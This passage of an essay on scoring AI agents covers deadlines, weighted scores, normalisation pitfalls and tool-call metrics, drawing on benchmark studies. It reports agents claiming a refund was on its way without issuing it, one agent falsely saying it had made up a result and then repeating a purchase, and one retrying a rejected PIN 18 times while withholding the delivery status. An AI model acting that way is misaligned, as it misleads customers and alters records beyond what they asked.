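Suppose agent A handles 70% of exchanges correctly within one minute and 75% within five, while agent B manages 50% and 85%. A is the better choice for a customer waiting in a chat window, and B for requests that arrive by email. An evaluator who doesn't know how people will use the agent can publish the success rate at several deadlines.

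Most benchmarks have a time limit, but it is often too long to affect the result. Banerjee and colleagues stop a run after 1,200 seconds and count it as a failure if a person confirms that the agent was making no progress. In their main test of 16 models, no run reached the limit. A limit on steps is a poor substitute because steps vary in how long they take. Agent S2 and GTA1 completed the same task in 50 and 54 steps, but GTA1 took almost twice as long.

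### A single weighted score

A single score is convenient for a ranking, but someone has to decide how many seconds a percentage point of success is worth. PARADISE, which Marilyn Walker and colleagues proposed in 1997 for spoken dialogue systems, takes the weights from users. People carry out tasks with the system and then rate how satisfied they were. A regression finds the combination of task success and costs, such as elapsed time and number of turns, that best predicts their ratings:

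performance = α × *N*(κ) − *w*<sub>1</sub> × *N*(*c*<sub>1</sub>) − *w*<sub>2</sub> × *N*(*c*<sub>2</sub>) − …

Here κ (kappa) measures success, each *c* is a cost, and α and the *w*'s come from the regression. *N* subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which puts seconds, turns and success on a common scale.

The method ties the weights to what users report, which is an advantage over having a committee pick them. But the weights describe the people and systems in the original data. A caller to a 1990s timetable service had to sit through every turn, whereas someone using an agent may do other work while it runs. Even the direction of an effect can differ, since Tan and colleagues found that chat users rated replies as more thoughtful after a longer wait. User satisfaction also can't show how much weight to give money that only the operator spends. An evaluator could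 estimate new weights from new ratings, but these could be very uncertain, because users' star ratings were hard to predict in the PULSE study.

The common scale creates a problem of its own. Take three agents and give success a weight of 0.5 and time a weight of 0.25:

| | Success (%) | Time (seconds) | Time if C is slow (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Agent B | 84 | 120 | 120 |
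| Agent C | 70 | 90 | 600 |

With the first set of times, A beats B by 0.27. If C takes 600 seconds instead, the standard deviation of the times grows tenfold, so the one-minute difference between A and B hardly counts. B then beats A by 0.28, even though neither has changed. An evaluator can prevent this by fixing the average and standard deviation in advance.

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for industrial agents that relied on a weighted score. The score combined different kinds of quality, not overhead, but it had similar weaknesses. One component was supposed to count for 10% but had almost no effect, because it ran from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100. On the correct scale, it would have swapped the top two teams, who were 0.23 points apart. Patel and colleagues also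 tried 80 combinations of weights and scales, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

A score in money is easier to defend. The table with $2 per failure is also a weighted score, but a shop can estimate what a failed request costs it and recalculate the total with a different figure. The shop could also add a cost for each minute a customer waits, though that would be harder to estimate.

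### When an extra tool call is worth making

Banerjee and colleagues' results don't support the general rule that fewer tool calls are better, which scores assume when they penalise every call. Nemotron Super 3 120B made the fewest calls, averaging 2.1 per task, and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning made the most, averaging 7.7. Both ranked near the bottom, with success rates of 66% and 64%.

Agents often left out necessary tool calls. In 650 runs across the 16 models, the agent's reply was acceptable but the run failed on other grounds. In 508 of these, the agent had skipped a required action or hadn't repeated it often enough. For example, an agent that tells a customer her refund is on its way without issuing it makes one fewer tool call, but it hasn't completed the task.

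Three of the benchmark's recorded runs show how different extra calls can be:

- A user asked to transfer $1,000 from an account that held $180. The agent first called a tool that checks whether a transfer is valid, and the tool rejected it. The user corrected the amount to $50, and the agent checked again and made the transfer. Both checks were worthwhile, although neither moved any money.
- After a successful $15.50 purchase, a user asked for details that the agent didn't have. The agent wrongly said it had made up its earlier result, then carried out the whole purchase again. The customer ended up with 310 loyalty points instead of 155.
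- A user wanted to know the status of an order. The agent tried 18 times to verify the user with the same rejected PIN. It had already found out that the order had been delivered, but never said so, and the run ended after ten minutes.

The repeated PIN mostly wasted time, while the repeated purchase changed records that someone would have to correct. A count of tool calls doesn't reflect this difference, and the second run has fewer calls (10) than the third (19). Evaluators could at least keep separate counts of calls that change something and calls that only read or check.

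A check is worth making if

chance that it prevents an error × cost of the error > cost of the check

In the lamp exchange, the agent re-read the order after filing the exchange. If that extra call costs half a cent and prevents a $10 mistake once in every 500 exchanges, it saves an average of 2 cents per exchange. Penalising the call in the score would encourage developers to remove a check that saves four times what it costs.

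Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OSWorld-MCP*, propose a way to score whether an agent used tools when it should. They gave desktop agents 158 ready-made functions, such as one that installs an extension in a single step, as an alternative to clicking and typing. "Tool" here means only these functions. Reviewers examined 361 tasks and decided that a tool would make 250 of them substantially more efficient and the other 111 not. The tool invocation rate is

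(successes with a tool where one helps + successes without a tool where none helps) / all tasks

The best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, had a tool invocation rate of 36.3%, which Jia and colleagues take as a sign that models used tools too little. But only successful runs count towards this rate, so it can't exceed the success rate, which was 43.3%. Claude therefore made the choice the reviewers preferred in 84% of its successful runs (36.3/43.3), and the low rate comes mostly from failed tasks. Counting only successful runs also helps to explain why models with higher tool invocation rates had higher success rates. Reporting the success rate and the 84% separately would be clearer.

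The tools were often useful. With up to 50 steps allowed per task, the tools raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 13.3% to 27.2% and cut its average number of steps from 40 to 30. Qwen2.5-VL barely improved and took more steps with the tools than without them, so access to tools doesn't ensure that a model uses them well.

The tool invocation rate applies to a whole task, so an agent that called the right tool once would score the same as one that called it 18 times and eventually succeeded. Scoring individual calls would take more work, because a rater would have to read the trajectory and decide whether each call was necessary, a reasonable check or a waste. Raters would probably agree about the lamp agent's identical look-ups, but they might well disagree about whether it needed to open four old orders.
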